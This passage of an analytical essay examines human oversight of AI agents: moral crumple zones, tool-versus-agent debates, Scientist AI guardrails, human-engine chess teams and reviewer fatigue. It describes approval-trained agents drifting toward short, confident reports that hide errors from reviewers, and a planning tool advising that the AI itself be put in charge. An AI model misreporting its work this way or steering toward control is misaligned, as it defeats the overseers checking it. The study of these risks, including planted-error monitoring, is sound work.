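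Unlike the Cigna figures, the campaign's pace does not measure how long anyone spent on a decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, and planners may have examined some targets months earlier.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human working with it, who had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

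One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, and many accounts blamed them. But years of reliable automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just as the speed sensors failed.

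Elish's term "crumple zone" fits only when a person is held responsible for more than they could control. It does not fit the lawyers in *Mata*, even though the court penalised them and not the company that made ChatGPT. They had weeks to check a handful of citations, the training to do it and a professional duty to the court. The blame was fair because they had the means of effective control and did not use them.

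The Cigna doctors are a harder case. If the company expected them to clear thousands of claims, then it designed a review in which they had little chance of noticing a mistake, while their signatures made each denial look like medical judgement. Elish describes this kind of arrangement. But the doctors could have refused to sign files they had not read, and the lawsuit and most of the public blame have been directed at Cigna.

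For Minab, it could be true that "a human makes the final decision" without this showing much about who was responsible. An officer who approved the target after seeing only old intelligence and a confident recommendation could take the blame for the system's failure, as Elish describes. But if commanders had a warning and went ahead, blaming "over-reliance on AI" would shift attention from their decision to a machine. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need records of what the officers saw, how long they had, and who received the warnings.

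## Whether AI will stay assistive as it becomes more capable

A law that requires a human decision can keep a person in the process long after that person stops improving the result. Whether AI stays assistive in more than this formal sense depends on whether developers can build very capable systems that only advise, and whether anyone would choose them over agents.

### Tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. In his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both kinds of system calculate which action would most increase some measure. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including likely side effects and good alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. His example of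 a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than most people but leaves the driving to them. He expected even AI with general human abilities to work as a tool by default.

Karnofsky assumed that programmers can separate the calculation from the action. They can in a route planner, but only partly in a coding agent, which has to edit code and run tests to finish its calculation. A programmer can restore much of the separation by confining the agent to a copy of the project and deciding later whether to adopt the result, but must then judge a long piece of work all at once.

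He also assumed that the summary would tell people what they need to know. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute treated the proposal as a planning oracle, a system that answers questions about what to do. A map can show an entire route, but a plan for a national power grid has too many consequences to list. Something has to choose which ones to mention, and if it leaves out the worst one, the user's approval is no safeguard.

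*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a planning tool how to use their resources most effectively, the best plan may be to put the AI in charge, since the AI is one of those resources. The person can refuse, but the advice might be good, and programmers who turn on an agent's automatic mode have reached much the same conclusion on their own.

### The economic case for augmentation

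The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made an economic case for assistive AI, separate from concerns about safety. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that machines built to imitate people replace them and weaken their bargaining power, while people whose abilities are extended by machines are still needed and can claim a share of the gains. He imagined an inventor automating every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had pottery and tunics for almost no work, but only the kinds of goods they already knew how to make. Brynjolfsson thought companies automate too much, partly because American tax law favours capital over wages.

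Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue in *How AI Fails Us* that aiming for autonomous systems tends to concentrate power and decisions in an engineering elite.

Augmentation in this sense is about what people can do and earn, and only indirectly about who decides. A shop owner whose AI agents handle orders, translation and advertising without asking for approval can do far more than before, but reviews almost nothing. Higher taxes on capital might preserve jobs like the shop owner's without requiring anyone to check the AI's output.

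### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more technical way of keeping AI out of the agent's role in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations without trying to please people or achieve anything in the world. One part generates theories that could account for the data. Another answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighting each by its probability:

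P(answer) = sum over theories of P(answer given theory) × P(theory given data).

The system could help researchers directly or act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's risky actions. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, and the system considers three theories:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover files | 90% | 0% | 0.0% |
| A backup someone may need | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
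| The only copy of live data | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

The total risk is 2.6 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the deletion, even though the most likely theory is that deleting would do no harm.

Real problems have far too many theories to list, so the system would have to approximate the sum, and its estimates would be least reliable for situations unlike its training data. The system is assistive when it answers a researcher's questions, but as a guardrail it would supervise an agent that may otherwise run with no human approval. Claude Code and Codex already have second models that review actions as guardrails, but these are ordinary language models and do not weigh theories in this way.

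### Why users might choose agents

The writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AI would be unstable even if it were safe. One economic reason is that people mostly want results rather than advice. Someone using a map, for example, would rather be at the destination. Another is that a person who approves each step limits how fast the whole process can run. The table shows this limit for a task that needs an hour of human review.

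| Agent's working time | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 8 hours | 7 hours | 1.1 times as fast |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times |

The reviewer works equally fast in every row of the table, but a better agent could have done more in the time it spends waiting for review. In high-frequency trading, Gwern's example, the delay alone would ruin a firm. Most work can tolerate longer delays. If an hour of review prevents errors that would take two hours to repair, it is still worth doing however fast the agent is.

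The other part of the argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses what to look at learns faster than one that takes whatever data it gets. Suppose an unknown threshold lies between 0 and 1, and each test shows whether a given point is above or below it. Locating the threshold to within a thousandth takes on the order of 1,000 tests at random points, but only 10 if each test halves the remaining range. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

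Evidence from current systems suggests that AI will not stay purely assistive as it becomes more capable. METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Code completion cannot do this because it doesn't run the code, and nobody can write 27 hours of work correctly without running any of it. Demand has also moved towards automation. Anthropic found in 2025 that 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about half of use on its chat site. However, people who connect software to a model probably intend to automate something. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* also cites commercial demand to explain why laboratories build agents.

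But the intelligence argument shows only that a system benefits from searching, experimenting and running tests, not that it benefits from merging the code or sending the email without permission. An agent can do all its learning in a sandbox and leave the step that affects other people to a person. The pressure to remove that person comes from the cost of their time, so the case that AI won't stay assistive rests mostly on the economic argument.

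Demand for unsupervised agents is also less clear than demand for agents in general. In *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey by the AI vendor Anthropic, 86 per cent of organisations used coding agents for production code, while 42 per cent trusted them to lead development work under human oversight.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence could take the form of many AI services instead of a single powerful agent. Gwern summarises him as expecting narrow tools to win economically. So far, companies have mostly preferred one general model for many jobs, though they can still give each copy a narrow task and few permissions.

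### Human reviewers as the bottleneck

Anthropic's own use of agents is an early test of the economic argument. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

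Human attention is clearly scarce at Anthropic, but it is less clear how much is lost when agents wait for it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent is not paid a salary, so nothing is lost by letting it wait if the person is doing something more valuable.

The employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents. That moves people from approving individual actions to supervising a process, which may give them more or less control depending on what the monitoring tools show. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian also questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic sells the agents and was preparing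 for a possible stock market listing at the time.

### Chess teams of humans and engines

Chess players were among the first people to work with machines that had overtaken them. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a chess program. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without computers. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation, but six games are weak evidence for this.

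In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs to search the right positions more deeply. This skill did not require playing better than the engines.

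That advantage did not last, but it is hard to say when it ended. Gwern writes that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Players later let engines do most of the play and chose between their suggestions. From around 2007, games increasingly depended on human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

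Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016) gives figures that point to a later date. In a 2014 freestyle event, teams of humans and engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42. But these totals can't show that the people made the difference unless we also know how many entrants of each kind there were and what hardware they used. Correspondence chess, which allows engines, is no more conclusive, because most top-level games now end in draws. Even a player who finds slightly better moves than the engine would seldom win more games.

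As AI improves, a person can become a liability without showing poor judgement. If a chess player working with an engine clicks on the wrong square once in 1,000 moves, a 60-move game has about a 6 per cent chance of containing such a slip. While the engine is weaker, the player's good choices between its moves could easily make up for that. Once the engine is so strong that those choices improve the result in only 2 per cent of games, the team would do better to let the engine move the pieces.

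### What chess lacks

Chess players agree on what winning is, and they know the result within hours. An engine can therefore play millions of games against itself and learn from every outcome. The board of the fictional farming cooperative had not decided what productivity meant, so an agent could not have learned which measure was right, however much it practiced.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. People may therefore remain useful for longer in work where nobody can score the result, although their usefulness is also hardest to prove there.

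When people disagree about goals, they have a reason to make the decision themselves, regardless of how accurate the AI is. If farmers disagree about whether large producers should count for more, a machine that predicts the vote perfectly does not settle the matter for them. They may still want a say, and someone to argue with. But disagreement about goals does not guarantee that people will keep control. The analysts in that trial mostly adopted whichever measure the agent favoured.

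Chess moves carry no legal penalties, but lawyers and doctors who review insurance claims have legal duties. Such duties can keep people making the decisions well past the point where chess players gave up doing so, and they give professionals a reason to check the AI's suggestions. They can also leave someone signing files faster than anyone could read them.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

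Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society think current agents make this outcome likely. Their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice but still has to take over in rare, difficult cases.

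Agents add to the problem because the person using them also has to supervise them. That person wants the task finished, and has to approve plans, tool calls and file changes that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Because they do less of the work themselves, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. Suppose a company trains its agent to produce reports that users approve, and users always approve correct work:

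| Style of report | Wrong results | Errors users catch | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with doubts | 10% | 60% | 94% |
| Short and confident | 20% | 20% | 96% |

Training on approval would favour the confident style even if no developer intended it, and even though that style comes with twice as many errors. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and a company can interrupt it by independently checking a sample of approved work.

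They group their remedies into six kinds. Evidence from earlier sections bears on each of them, though little of it is a direct test.

| Remedy | Example | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Answering first reduced overreliance in one experiment but did not help physicians notice a failing system |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about consequential actions and groups related changes | Testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after many prompts |
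| Behavioural monitoring | Supervisors plant known errors and track review times | Planted commands exposed a catch rate of about 14 per cent |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Studies of colonoscopy disagree about how much skill doctors lose |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | The fall in rejections over a session could reflect fatigue |
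| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, and no output targets | The share of code that people reviewed fell at a company that aimed to double its output |

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, seem the most useful of these because they measure the catch rate directly. A reviewer who sees two a day produces 200 results in 100 working days, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50 per cent to within about 7 points. Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, which may keep reviewers alert. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

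Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge while an agent takes actions, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They partly accept that better tools would help, but doubt that any interface can cure fatigue or supply missing expertise. They also argue that nobody has shown that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and that AI trained on human ratings inherits the raters' weaknesses.

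The replies are reasonable, but the central claim goes further than the evidence. Some of that evidence is programmers' own accounts of tedium, and some is a preliminary brain-activity study of people writing essays. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no significant loss after months with AI. The evidence that people supervise agents badly is much stronger than the evidence that supervising made them bad at it. This distinction affects which remedies would help, since regular practice without AI would do little for someone who never had the skill or the time.

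### How fast organisations change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Faster drug discovery, for example, does not shorten clinical trials, so they ask how testing could become faster too. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Two of them set out the underlying view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

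This seems to leave more time than Mitchell and colleagues allow, but slow organisational change does not necessarily keep people in control. A company can switch on an agent's automatic mode in an afternoon, while rotating staff, rewriting targets and retraining reviewers takes months or years. If slow organisational change delays the disruption, it will delay these remedies too.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) shows some of these changes under way. The researchers held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. They chose the companies for variety, and the sample is not representative, as Faisal points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). All were Anthropic's customers, so companies that had tried AI and dropped it are probably missing.

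Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that two companies had eliminated jobs through automation, but two-thirds were hiring less because of AI. Among uses where interviewees described a benefit, it was higher output in 55 per cent, lower costs in 19 per cent and a direct benefit to employees in only 7 per cent. This partly matches what Brynjolfsson hoped for, since AI mostly helped companies do more, but workers had not obviously gained much of the proceeds.

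Interviewees often valued AI most where the company had reorganised work around it. At a construction firm, a project manager used to phone every site each morning to compile a daily report. An agent now does this, and the manager spends the time discussing larger problems with clients. Other companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester into one. A person in the merged job directs more of the work but has fewer colleagues who might notice a mistake. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a description of the general approach as moving people to tasks "that AI can't yet accomplish". Companies may have to move them again if AI becomes able to do those tasks too.

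Automating work to save time can conflict with human oversight. Huxiu describes a company that introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double its reviewers' speed and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90 per cent. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. Managers considered offering gift cards to get the slower reviewers to work faster. Huxiu does not report who caught more errors, and without that figure the company could reward its most careful reviewers for no longer reading the documents.

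Reduced hiring creates a slower problem, because today's juniors are the people who would check AI's work in ten years. A law firm in the study no longer needed junior lawyers to write some first drafts, so it had them review and revise the AI's drafts alongside senior lawyers. This keeps an experienced person involved and gives the junior a reason to ask questions. But reviewing may not teach juniors as much as drafting did, since the engineers in the Trio trial learned more on average when they wrote the code themselves.
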